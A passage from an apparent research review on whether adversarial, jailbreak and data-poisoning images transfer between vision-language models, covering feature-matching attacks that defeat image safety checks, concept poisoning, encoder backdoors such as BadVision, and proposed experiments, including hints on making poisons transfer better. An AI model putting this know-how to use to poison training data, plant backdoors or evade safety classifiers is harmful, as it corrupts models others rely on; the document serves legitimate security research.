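A jailbreak has to overcome more than a wrong description does, because many VLMs have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but none has been trained to refuse to describe a market scene. Even an image that perfectly imitated another photograph on every VLM, and so always produced a wrong caption, might never make a model explain how to commit a crime. Schaeffer and colleagues' images also had to work with many requests on many topics, whereas M-Attack needs one picture to resemble one other picture.

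Feature matching can still defeat a safety measure that depends on the model recognizing what an image shows. Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether images contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. On average, GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe images before O-Attack altered them and 9.1% afterward. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models still applied the rule but misread the images, describing violent pictures as ordinary scenes, such as people walking near a wall.

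The effect also carries over to questions the attacker did not plan for. In a test with ordinary questions about images, O-Attack reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. We would expect this if the attack changes how the model represents the image. A poisoner wants a similar effect, with the poisoned concept affecting the answers to many different questions.

Output steering also fails for reasons other than refusals. Bailey and colleagues' images only had to make the model produce one fixed sentence, yet they also failed to transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2. Safety training in these early models probably did not cause this. Even this failure is not directly comparable with M-Attack's success, because an exact sentence is a much harder target than a description that a judge rates above 0.3.

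The number of surrogate models and the limit on pixel changes cannot explain the difference either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their jailbreak images on eight VLMs at once and set no limit on pixel changes. Both choices should have helped the images transfer, but they failed to, while M-Attack succeeded with three encoders and a limit.

### Evidence against a simple division

Zhang and colleagues come closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They tested a method by Schlarmann and Hein that optimises the image to change the model's final output, along with others that disturb only the encoder's features. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the output-based attack spoiled 28.4% of LLaVA's captions, while two feature-based attacks spoiled 41.8% and 46.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the output-based attack spoiled 26.8%, compared with 24.2% and 31.4% for the same two feature-based attacks.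 On InternVL3, it spoiled 23.0%, compared with 24.6% and 31.6%.

The feature-based attacks had a clear lead on LLaVA, which uses an encoder much like the main surrogate, but a small or inconsistent lead elsewhere. All of these attacks were untargeted. An output-based attack normally needs a complete VLM as its surrogate, while a feature-based attack needs only an encoder, so the figures may reflect the choice of surrogate as well as the attack's objective. Still, if steering the output ruined transfer, the output-based attack should have done much worse.

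Two other papers suggest that output-based attacks can be made to transfer. *Towards Building Model/Prompt-Transferable Attackers against Large Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on the mutual information between the model's outputs and the image, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The attack strengthens the link between the output and the altered patterns and weakens the link with the original content. Cai, Liu and colleagues report significant transfer to models with different structures and to prompts with different meanings. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor transfer of jailbreak images to overfitting to a single surrogate and proposes a method meant to avoid it. But overfitting to a single surrogate can't be the whole explanation,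 since Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even with eight surrogates.

The strongest evidence that optimising through the whole model does not prevent transfer comes from poisoning. Jian and Yang optimised their images through the whole surrogate, and the images still partly worked on other VLMs.

Their objective may be closer to feature matching than it appears, however. Consider a simplified model in which a single readout w turns the image features φ into the score of the "Trump" answer minus that of the "Biden" answer. Jian and Yang want training on the poisoned image p to lower this score for ordinary photographs o of Trump. If only w is trained, the two gradients that they align are:

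g_t = average of φ(o)

g_p = c φ(p)

where c is a positive number that depends on the current answer. The quantity they maximise then becomes:

cos(g_t, g_p) = cos( average of φ(o), φ(p) )

In this simplified case, aligning the gradients means making the poisoned image's features point in the same direction as those of Trump's photographs, which is feature matching with many targets at once. The two attacks differ in practice because a real VLM has many more weights, and its gradients also depend on the text and on everything between the encoder and the answer. The large gap between their success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B confirms that other factors matter too. But the derivation suggests why an attack that runs through the whole model could still transfer. The attacker's objective may matter more for transfer than which parts of the surrogate the gradient passes through.

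Feature matching also often fails, so it cannot be sufficient for transfer. AttackVLM barely affected LLaVA, and M-Attack succeeded on only 5% of images for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Jian and Yang found feature matching weak even on the surrogate and did not test whether those images transferred. The inference-time results make it plausible that feature-matching poisons can affect models with other encoders, but they do not show that such poisons would transfer better than Jian and Yang's.

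### A matched experiment

Existing studies vary the source of the gradient and the goal of the attack at once. Feature matching uses a gradient from the encoder alone to make an image look like something else to the model, while jailbreak images are made with a gradient from the whole model to force a particular response.

To separate them, a researcher would start with one set of photographs and one set of complete VLMs as surrogates, and make three versions of each photograph:

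- one whose encoder features match those of a target image
- one optimised through the whole model until it gives a correct description of the target image
- one optimised through the whole model until it gives a fixed, harmless sentence unrelated to any picture

The literature mostly lacks the second version, which has the same goal as the first and the same route as the third. The harmless sentence keeps refusals out of the comparison, and a later jailbreak version could measure how much safety training adds.

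All three would need the same pixel budget, amount of computation and random cropping. Cropping matters because M-Attack's success depended on it, and an output-based attack might gain just as much. The victims should include models with and without the surrogates' encoders. For each victim, the researcher would also record the answers to unaltered photographs and to photographs with random noise. The researcher would score every condition both by whether the victim gave the desired answer and by how much more likely that answer became, because a strict test for the sentence and a lenient one for the description could produce a difference by themselves.

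The goal would be the cause if the first two versions transferred about equally well and the third failed, and the route would be the cause if only the first transferred. The test could be adapted to poisoning by training copies of each victim on the first two sets of images, with identical captions, and another copy on the unaltered photographs. This would show whether feature matching keeps its advantage once the victim trains on the images.

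## How much shared or similar encoders explain

One simple explanation for partial transfer is that the surrogate and the victim use the same or similar vision encoders. This explanation works well when the encoders are identical but is much less reliable when they are only related. Some poisoned images have also worked on victims whose encoders had no obvious connection to the surrogate's.

### When both models use the same frozen encoder

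If both models use the same frozen encoder F, a feature-matching poison has the same features in both. The attacker has already brought F(p) close to F(o), and the victim's language model has no influence on that. A connector cannot undo the match either. For one that multiplies the features by a matrix W:

‖F(p)W − F(o)W‖ ≤ σ_max ‖F(p) − F(o)‖

Here σ_max, the largest singular value of W, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Two images with nearly identical features before the connector therefore have similar features after it.

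In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how attacks on an encoder carry over to the models built on it. Their method uses only the encoder and makes an image's patch features as unlike the originals as possible. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, images perturbed using CLIP lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 115.5 to 3.7. The same attack lowered the score of OpenFlamingo, a VLM with a different connector and language model, from 79.7 to 3.6. These attacks were untargeted, so they show that damage to the features carries over, not that a match to a target's features does, but both effects carry over because the models use the attacked encoder.

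The match is exact only if both models prepare the image in the same way. Shrinking an image, for example, averages neighbouring pixels and can blur the alteration. Jian and Yang randomly resized or cropped their poisoned images before training Qwen3-VL-2B on them, and the identity attack still succeeded about 90% of the time at a poison rate of 3%. JPEG compression disrupted the attack more on the car task, where it stayed weak even at higher poison rates.

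The attacker also has to match the right output, which for most VLMs means the patch vectors. With a budget of 4/255, Mei and colleagues lowered LLaVA's caption score to 7.1 by attacking the patch vectors, but only to 25.5 by attacking the summary vector.

A test on a "different VLM" can effectively be a grey-box test if both models use the same vision encoder, as InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 do. Success in such a test would be little evidence that the poisoned images transfer to victims with other encoders.

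*Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a study of images that mislead VLMs across many prompts, reports that targeted attacks transfer notably better between models with similar encoders, such as from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP. But a shared encoder does not guarantee transfer. An image that Bailey and colleagues made using LLaVA and InstructBLIP together never got BLIP-2 to produce the exact sentence they wanted.

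Few newer model families use the same encoder in every model. Google's Gemma 3 is an exception. According to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), all three sizes use the same frozen SigLIP encoder, so a feature match made on the smallest should carry over to the largest. The developers of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL instead trained the encoder together with the rest of each model.

### When the encoder itself carries the backdoor

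Sharing an encoder creates a second risk, unrelated to poisoned images, that an attacker could tamper with the encoder before anyone builds a VLM on it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduced one such attack, BadVision.

The attacker first searches for one faint pattern that, when added to any picture, moves its features towards those of a chosen target image. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder so that this pattern brings the features much closer to the target, while ordinary pictures keep nearly their original features. The fine-tuning also trains the encoder to ignore other perturbations, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. Every VLM built on the tampered encoder inherits the backdoor. In Liu and Zhang's tests on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the models gave captions about the target for 98% to 100% of the pictures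 with the pattern.

Liu and Zhang also compared BadVision with Shadowcast, using a picture of a cat as the destination. Shadowcast succeeded only 3.4% of the time when they crafted its poisons from a random mix of photographs and tested the model on general photographs, but 86.0% of the time when they used golden retrievers for both crafting and testing. Shadowcast links one region of feature space to a false description, and a random mix of photographs doesn't fall in one region, so the 3.4% reflects a task that Shadowcast was not designed for. Neither figure measures transfer, because the attacker had the victim's own encoder in both cases.

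The "Transferable" column in the comparison records whether a backdoor in the 7B version of LLaVA also works in the 13B version without further training. BadVision passes and Shadowcast fails. BadVision's tampered encoder can be plugged into the larger model, but Shadowcast changes the connector and language model, whose weights do not fit a model of another size. The column does not measure whether the poisoned images would work on both models. They should, because both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 use the same frozen CLIP encoder, and Shadowcast reached 88.0% on golden retrievers when Liu and Zhang trained the 13B version.

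### Related encoders

If the victim model uses a different encoder, the alteration will usually move the image's features only part of the way to the target's. For one baseline, Liu and Zhang added a single perturbation to many pictures and showed them to LLaVA with its original encoder. On five datasets, the average cosine similarity between the pictures' features and the target's was 0.515, 0.538, 0.548, 0.560 and 0.632, and the captions described the target in 10%, 15%, 21%, 26% and 53% of cases, respectively. The captions thus described the target much more often on datasets where the features were closer to it, though the datasets also differ in other ways. A poisoner might not need to move the features as far, because the victim trains on the altered image.

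Zhang and colleagues provide the widest comparison of victim models with different encoders. They made all the images below on one CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, with a budget of 8/255. The third column gives the share of captions that a judge model found not to fit the original picture. The fourth shows how much the attack lowered the average CLIP similarity between the caption and the original picture. The last gives error rates on a ten-way classification task before and after the attack.

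| Victim | Encoder | Captions judged wrong | Fall in caption similarity | Classification errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 0.129 | 54.0% to 99.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 55.4% | 0.018 | 7.2% to 65.2% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 0.017 | 28.4% to 84.0% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 0.015 | 17.2% to 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own encoder | 39.0% | 0.012 | 9.6% to 51.0% |
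| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 0.012 | 13.4% to 54.6% |

Zhang and colleagues treat LLaVA as a victim model that shares the surrogate's encoder, but measured by caption similarity, LLaVA behaves much more like BLIP-2 than like OpenFlamingo. This is probably because LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP, which OpenAI made by further training the standard 224-pixel version. If the surrogate was the standard version, as its name suggests, the two encoders are closely related but not identical.

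OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model, which misclassified more than half the pictures before any attack. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA's captions collapsed as completely as OpenFlamingo's in Mei and colleagues' experiments, where the encoders matched. If the 336-pixel version is the cause, even modest further training can protect a victim from much of an attack, and a poisoner needs the exact version of the encoder rather than one with the same name.

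EVA-CLIP is more distantly related to CLIP. Its makers first trained it to predict CLIP's features for hidden parts of an image. Mei and colleagues found that images made on CLIP with a perturbation budget of 16/255 lowered the caption score by 43% on MiniGPT-4, which uses EVA-CLIP. The same attack lowered Qwen-VL's score by only 5%. Qwen-VL's encoder is also called CLIP, but it is a much larger network that was trained separately. How an encoder was trained may therefore matter more than its name, though this rests on one model of each kind.

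Shadowcast's black-box tests probably ran between EVA-CLIP and CLIP, so they may have been among the easier tests of transfer between different encoders. It would be risky to expect similar results on a VLM with an unrelated encoder.

A shared architecture does not make two encoders interchangeable. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) reports tests on ALBEF and TCL, two vision-language models that have the same architecture but were trained with different objectives. Images made on one model were not as successful on the other.

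### Encoders trained separately

Between 33% and 41% of the captions from InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL were wrong, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the judge rejects captions of unaltered pictures. Another of their experiments, in which they kept LLaVA as the victim and changed the surrogate, allows a rough estimate.

| Surrogate | LLaVA's captions judged wrong | Change in caption similarity |
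|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | −0.018 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | −0.005 |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | −0.004 |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | +0.001 |

Meta's DINOv2 was trained on images without captions. The poisoned images made using it did not lower caption similarity, yet the judge still counted 19.6% of the captions as wrong. The judge probably rejects nearly a fifth of LLaVA's captions even without an effective attack, so the altered pixels may account for only about half of the 34.2% counted as wrong for SigLIP.

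Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better when the surrogate's encoder is closer to the victim's. The ordering in the table fits that conclusion, but CLIP ViT-L/14 might also just be a good surrogate for any victim. Images made with it lowered InternVL3's caption similarity nearly as much as LLaVA's, even though InternVL3 has a different encoder. Separating the two explanations would require testing every surrogate on every victim, including SigLIP's images on a VLM that uses SigLIP.

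Their comparison of which image patches matter most to each encoder also suggests that separately trained encoders have little in common. They selected the most important fifth of the patches for each encoder, then divided the number of patches in both encoders' sets by the number in at least one. The score was 0.156 for SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.095 for SigLIP and the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. Two random selections would score about 0.11.

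Mei and colleagues found even less transfer in the opposite direction. Images made with the encoder of Qwen-VL or mPLUG-Owl2, another VLM, ruined that model's captions. But LLaVA's caption scores on these images were 119.4 and 114.5, about the same as for unaltered pictures. Mei and colleagues suggest that these encoders have become specialised to their own VLMs. If so, a poisoner might do better with a plain CLIP model than with a newer VLM's encoder, at least when matching features.

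### Why robust encoders make better surrogates

Transfer can also work well in one direction and fail in the other. Mei and colleagues tested FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Either can replace the original encoder in LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The table gives caption scores, so a lower number means a more successful attack. The budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others.

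| Images made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images made on FARE lowered the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP by about two thirds. (The paper's text gives an average of 58.5% for models with CLIP, which does not match its table.) Images made on CLIP lowered the score of LLaVA with FARE by 2%. FARE's images also harmed the three VLMs with other encoders far more than CLIP's did.

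Mei and colleagues' explanation is that a superficial pattern is enough to disrupt the features of ordinary CLIP but has little effect on FARE. A search on FARE therefore has to find a stronger change, which also disrupts other encoders. Klabunde and colleagues' results on robust image classifiers are consistent with this explanation.

Poisoned images transfer much better in one direction between CLIP and FARE than in the other. Encoder similarity alone does not easily explain this, because it is the same in both directions. Each encoder's fragility must also matter.

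Poisoners might therefore gain from crafting images on a robust encoder, but nobody seems to have tried this with concept poisoning. A poisoner has to bring an image's features close to a particular target, whereas Mei and colleagues only needed to push features away from their starting point. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the poisoner might not get a close match on a robust encoder, even if the match they did get transferred well.

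### Evidence against the shared-encoder explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed even on VLMs that shared the surrogate's encoder. This is weak evidence against the idea that shared encoders explain the transfer of feature-matching poisons, because feature matching does not depend on the surrogate's connector or language model.

Jian and Yang's images from Qwen3-VL-2B worked no better overall on Qwen3-VL-8B than on InternVL3.5. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the two Qwen models have different encoders, so the comparison tests whether encoders from the same series help transfer, and it gives no sign that they do. It doesn't test whether sharing the same encoder helps.

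Qwen3-VL-4B would be a better victim, because its encoder started from the same weights as the 2B model's. Gemma 3 would be even better, because its sizes share a frozen encoder. A researcher could craft images on one size of Gemma 3, then use them to poison both another size of Gemma 3 and a VLM of similar ability that has an unrelated encoder. The difference in gains between the two victims would show roughly how much the shared encoder contributes.

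The stronger evidence against the explanation is that Jian and Yang's images partly worked on InternVL3.5, whose encoder, InternViT, comes from a different developer than SigLIP 2. The unperturbed control rules out the text as the cause, so partial transfer does not require a shared encoder.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If separately trained encoders are becoming more alike, that could explain why some images transfer between them. Huh and colleagues proposed roughly this kind of convergence in 2024, in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data or modality.

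Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is that models' representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more limited "Aristotelian" view. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons, so the paper compares each score with those obtained after shuffling the data. With this control, overall similarity largely stopped growing with model size. Agreement on which inputs are close neighbours still increased, but agreement on how far apart those neighbours are did not.

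Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the trend, because it adjusts the highest score found across many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. Agreement about neighbours is thus the part of the hypothesis with the firmest support. For an image x and its k nearest neighbours N(x) in each model, one can measure it as:

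overlap(x) = |N_F(x) ∩ N_G(x)| / k

This agreement would help a poisoner in one respect. The attack requires different photographs of Trump to lie near each other in the victim's feature space. If the two encoders place the same images near each other, a concept that forms a tight group in the surrogate should also form one in the victim.

But the poisoned image also has to lie near those photographs, and two encoders that overlap heavily on ordinary pictures may still place it differently. CLIP and FARE encode ordinary pictures similarly enough that one can replace the other in LLaVA, yet images that ruin LLaVA's captions when it uses CLIP have almost no effect when it uses FARE.

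Taken literally, the hypothesis might predict that poisoned images will fail. If encoders converge because they increasingly capture what a picture shows, a better encoder should place an altered photograph of Biden among other photographs of Biden. The images would transfer only if the encoders also came to make the same mistakes, which is a separate claim.

The results so far show no clear link between transfer and capability. M-Attack, for example, shows opposite trends on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models. Researchers could test whether convergence drives transfer by including poisoned images in the neighbour comparison. They would craft the images on one encoder, run them through many others, and count how often the nearest photographs show the original concept. If convergence is the cause, that count should rise as the encoders become more capable, even for pairs trained by different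 developers on different data.

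## What training on the image adds, and what a black-box attacker cannot know

A victim of poisoning trains on the altered image, whereas a finished model only processes an adversarial image. This might be why poisoned images have partly worked on other VLMs while jailbreak images almost never have. The victim's own connector and language model learn the false link, so poisoning may depend less on transfer. No published experiment on VLMs has measured how much the training adds, and the older experiments on image classifiers give this explanation mixed support.

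### Why a weak match might be enough

An adversarial image has to succeed in a single pass through weights that the attacker cannot influence. If an alteration moves the victim's features only a third of the way from Biden to Trump, the victim will probably still answer "Biden" and the attack will fail.

For a poisoner, the same answer is no setback, since the caption says "Biden" anyway. The image only needs to carry some of the features that set Trump's photographs apart, so that each training step ties those features a little more closely to Biden's name. Many such images push the weights in the same direction. In the simplified model with a single readout w after a frozen encoder, n poisoned images p₁ to pₙ change w by roughly:

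c [φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₙ)]

The sum depends on the average of the poisoned images' features. Random errors in individual images therefore tend to cancel out, which helps the attacker, but a shortfall common to all of them does not. If the alterations don't change the features the victim's encoder produces, training on even a thousand poisoned images only teaches the model what Biden looks like.

### A toy example

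As an invented example, suppose the victim's encoder gives every picture two features. Pictures of the destination concept have the features (0, 1), pictures of the original concept have (1, 0), and the poisoned image has (a, 1 − a). Here a is the share of the match with the original concept that carries over to the victim's encoder, from 0 if the alteration has no effect to 1 if the match is perfect.

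The victim learns two weights, w₁ and w₂, and scores a picture by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A score of 1 means "this is the destination concept". Training uses one destination picture and one poisoned image, both labelled 1, and minimises:

(w₂ − 1)² + (a w₁ + (1 − a) w₂ − 1)² + 0.1 (w₁² + w₂²)

The last term is a ridge penalty, which favours small weights. An unaltered picture of the original concept then gets the score w₁, which works out as:

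w₁ = a(a + 0.1) / [1.1a² + 0.11 + 0.1(1 − a)²]

The table gives this score for three values of a, along with two variations. In one, the victim trains on ten copies of each picture. In the other, it trains on one copy of each plus one picture of the original concept with a true caption, labelled 0.

| Match on the victim (a) | One of each | Ten of each | One of each, plus one clean original |
|---|---|---|---|
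| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

At a = 0.3, the poisoned image is still much closer to the destination than to the original, yet training on it moves the output for the original nearly halfway to the false label. Repeating the image makes up for most of the shortfall, because with more copies the penalty counts for less and the solution moves towards the weights (1, 1), the only ones that fit both training images exactly.

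Copies of the poisoned image alone help much less. At a = 0.1, no number of copies raises the score above 0.22, because the model can fit them by increasing w₂ instead. The destination pictures, which are clean photographs of Biden, help the attacker in this example by holding w₂ near 1.

Clean photographs of Trump lower the score. A single one cuts it from 0.47 to 0.06 at a = 0.3 and from 0.90 to 0.43 at a = 0.9, so the drop is proportionally much larger when the match is weak. Ten copies of all three pictures leave the middle figure at 0.06. The attacker's images must outnumber the clean originals. With ten destination pictures, ten poisoned images and one clean original, the score recovers to 0.36.

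A real VLM is a harder target than this because it can usually recognize Trump before the poisoned training begins. It also answers "Biden" only when that answer becomes more likely than "Trump", so a score of 0.47 might produce no wrong answers.

### Poisoned image classifiers

Shadowcast's objective comes from attacks on image classifiers, where researchers have tested transfer more thoroughly. A classifier has a feature extractor, which does the job of a VLM's vision encoder, and a final layer that picks a class from the features. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) matched a poisoned image's features to those of one photograph they wanted the classifier to mislabel. They called this a feature collision.

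The first experiment froze the extractor and retrained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned image among 1,801 training images made the classifier mislabel the chosen photograph in all 1,099 trials. The final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. Here, training on an image whose features matched those of the chosen photograph did produce a wrong answer, but the attacker had the victim's own extractor and the match was very close.

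Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, removed that advantage. Contrary to the argument above, they also gave a reason to expect poisons to be harder to transfer than adversarial images. An adversarial image has to cross the decision boundary of a model that already exists, while a poisoner has to predict where the boundary will lie after training on data that includes the poison.

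Zhu and colleagues trained a final layer for each victim on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, including five pictures of ships poisoned to get one particular frog labelled as a ship. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any victim, even though they matched the features on 18 surrogate networks at once and allowed changes of about 25/255, three times Shadowcast's budget. Six of the eight victims had the same architecture as some of the surrogates but different weights. Zhu and colleagues call this grey-box, but in common VLM usage it would be black-box, because the attacker did not have the victim's extractor.

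Their own method, the convex polytope attack, drops the requirement that each poison match the target. It asks only that the target's features be a weighted average of the poisons' features:

φ(target) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + cₖφ(pₖ), with every c at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

The region that a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points. If the target, a frog, falls among the poisons in the victim's feature space, a classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" must label the frog "ship" too. This is easier to achieve than making the frog match the features of a single poison. The success rate was close to or above 50% on most victims.

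Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this search stops as soon as the target is inside the group of poisons. The target is then often near the edge, where a change of extractor can easily push it out. They fixed all the weights at 1/k, which puts the target at the centre and cut the time to craft five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47. A slower variant, which averages each poison's features over three randomly thinned copies of every surrogate, took 88 minutes. When the victim trained only the final layer, this variant's success rate, averaged over the course of the search, was about seven percentage points higher than that of the convex polytope attack. With the poisons limited to changes of 0.03, just under 8/255, the attack still had a 33% success rate, compared with 42.5% at 0.1. Success rose with the number of poisons, from 28% with three to 57.75%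 with ten.

The average of the poisons' features drives training in the single-readout model, and the centred version matches that average to the target. Shadowcast instead matches each image separately to a randomly chosen photograph of the original concept. Optimising a whole batch together might therefore help the poisons transfer.

These results still depended on the attacker knowing a lot. In most of the tests, the surrogates had trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. When the two sets of images did not overlap, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

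### Realistic conditions and many poisons

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, changing one condition at a time, and the attacks looked even weaker. The table gives the success rates for two of the attacks.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up close to the original study | 92% | 88% |
| Changes limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
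| Ordinary augmentation and a more common optimiser | 51% | 12% |
| Target photograph mirrored at test time | 7% | 40% |
| Victim with another architecture | 4% | 16% |

(The paper's text gives 19% rather than 12% for the polytope attack with augmentation.)

The fall after mirroring is less worrying for a VLM poisoner because the classifier attacks aim at one photograph, while Shadowcast's poisons match many photographs of the same concept. When Aghakhani and colleagues matched their five poisons to five views of a car instead of one, success on unseen views rose by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%.

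The drop with another architecture is the more important result. In a standardised test with 25 poisons among 2,500 images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the surrogate's extractor and 8.5% on two others. Schwarzschild and colleagues then added more poisons, which is the closest these studies come to testing whether repetition can make up for a weak match. The next table gives the results for feature collision.

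| Poisons | One surrogate, tested on the same extractor | One surrogate, tested on others | Several surrogates, tested on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 7% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 59% | 5% | 33% |
| 250 | 93% | 17% | 69% |

With one surrogate, using five times as much poison raised the attack's success rate from 23% to 93% on the extractor it was made for, but only from 7% to 17% on others. With several surrogates, the same increase raised it from 19.5% to 69%. Adding poison therefore helped much more when the match partly carried over than when it hardly did, much as the toy example suggests.

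The 69% should be treated with some caution, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not list the surrogates in the group, which may have included networks similar to the victims. The training data also had only 250 images per class, so 250 poisons from one class would have replaced every clean image in it.

Attacks that align gradients have transferred somewhat better. One is Witches' Brew, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Jian and Yang cite as a model for their own method. Training on its poisons pushes the weights in the direction that makes the classifier mislabel the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted 500 such poisons on a ResNet-18 and added them to the CIFAR-10 training set, where they made up 1% of the images. Networks trained from scratch on this data mislabelled the target 45% of the time if they were ResNet-18s, 25% if MobileNetV2s and 8% if VGG11s.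 The attack was thus between about a fifth and just over half as effective on the other two architectures as on ResNet-18, a range similar to the one for Jian and Yang's images on VLMs.

The classifier studies suggest that training on an image does not, in general, make transfer easy. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, while feature-matching poisons made on one network rarely do. For VLMs, poisons seem to transfer better than adversarial images, but the evidence mostly compares poisons with jailbreaks, which have a much harder goal.

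A fairer test would use the same images as adversarial inputs and as training data. Before training, a researcher would prompt the victim VLM to name the person in each poisoned image. If the output was "Biden" nearly every time, the images would have failed as adversarial inputs. If training on them then made the model label Trump as "Biden", and training on the unaltered photographs did not, the difference would have to come from training.

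### Resizing, cropping and compression

A black-box attacker does not know how an image will be processed before it reaches the encoder. Xu and colleagues found that Shadowcast still worked on all four tasks when LLaVA-1.5's training randomly resized and cropped the images, and that it worked better if the attacker had also done this while crafting the poisoned images. When they compressed every training image as a JPEG, the attack still worked on three of the four tasks. Crafting the poisoned images through a differentiable approximation of JPEG compression improved most of the results.

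Jian and Yang found similar variation between tasks. Their traffic-light attack succeeded about 90% of the time with resized or cropped images at a 4% poison rate, but needed more poison after JPEG compression.

In all these tests, the attacker had the victim's own encoder. The toy example gives a reason not to extend the results to a black-box attack. Suppose preprocessing removes a third of the match. If a falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the original's score drops only from 0.90 to 0.80, but if a falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the score drops from 0.47 to 0.28. Preprocessing that barely weakens a grey-box attack might therefore ruin a black-box attack that has already lost most of its match because the encoders differ.

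The published transfer results may already include the effect of resizing. MiniGPT-v2 takes images 448 pixels square, and LLaVA-1.5 takes them at 336. If Xu and colleagues saved their poisoned images at MiniGPT-v2's size, LLaVA-1.5 shrank them before encoding them, which may explain part of the strength the attack lost in transfer.

### Whether the encoder stays frozen

The argument from training assumes that only the parts after the encoder learn. If the encoder learns too, training can undo the match. Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small network on CIFAR-10. They crafted a poisoned frog image whose features matched those of an airplane image, then trained all the layers. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features returned to those of ordinary frogs, while the final decision boundary hardly moved. The airplane's features stayed where they were, and the attack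 failed.

The correct label causes this, because training on it pushes the network to treat the poisoned image as what it shows. If the encoder is frozen, only the later layers can adjust to the label, and they do so by learning the false link. Training the encoder as well means that its error can be corrected directly.

Attackers of classifiers have found ways around this, but none are easy. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded about 60% of the time with 50 poisons, each blended with a 30% overlay of the target, a far larger change than 8/255 allows. Zhu and colleagues' attack almost never worked when it matched only the last layer's features. Matching several layers raised success above 60% on victims that shared an architecture with a surrogate, but GoogLeNet, whose design differed more, remained very hard to poison. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful use of correctly labeled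 poisons against deep networks trained from scratch.

No equivalent test seems to exist for concept poisoning of VLMs. Xu and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5's encoder frozen. Jian and Yang attached LoRA matrices to modules with names typical of language-model layers, so their encoders were probably frozen too. The makers of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 did train the encoders when they built those models, and an attacker cannot tell from outside whether the next training run will update the encoder.

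The length of training could matter too. Xu and colleagues' runs had fewer than 30 updates, and even a trainable encoder might change little in so few. Training on LLaVA-1.5's full instruction data with the same batch size would take about 5,200 updates.

### How much clean data surrounds the poison

Fifty poisoned pairs were enough for Shadowcast's strongest results on LLaVA-1.5's own encoder, but they were mixed with only 3,500 clean examples. An attacker would need to plant about 9,500 poisoned pairs to reach the same poison rate in LLaVA-1.5's full set of 665,000 examples.

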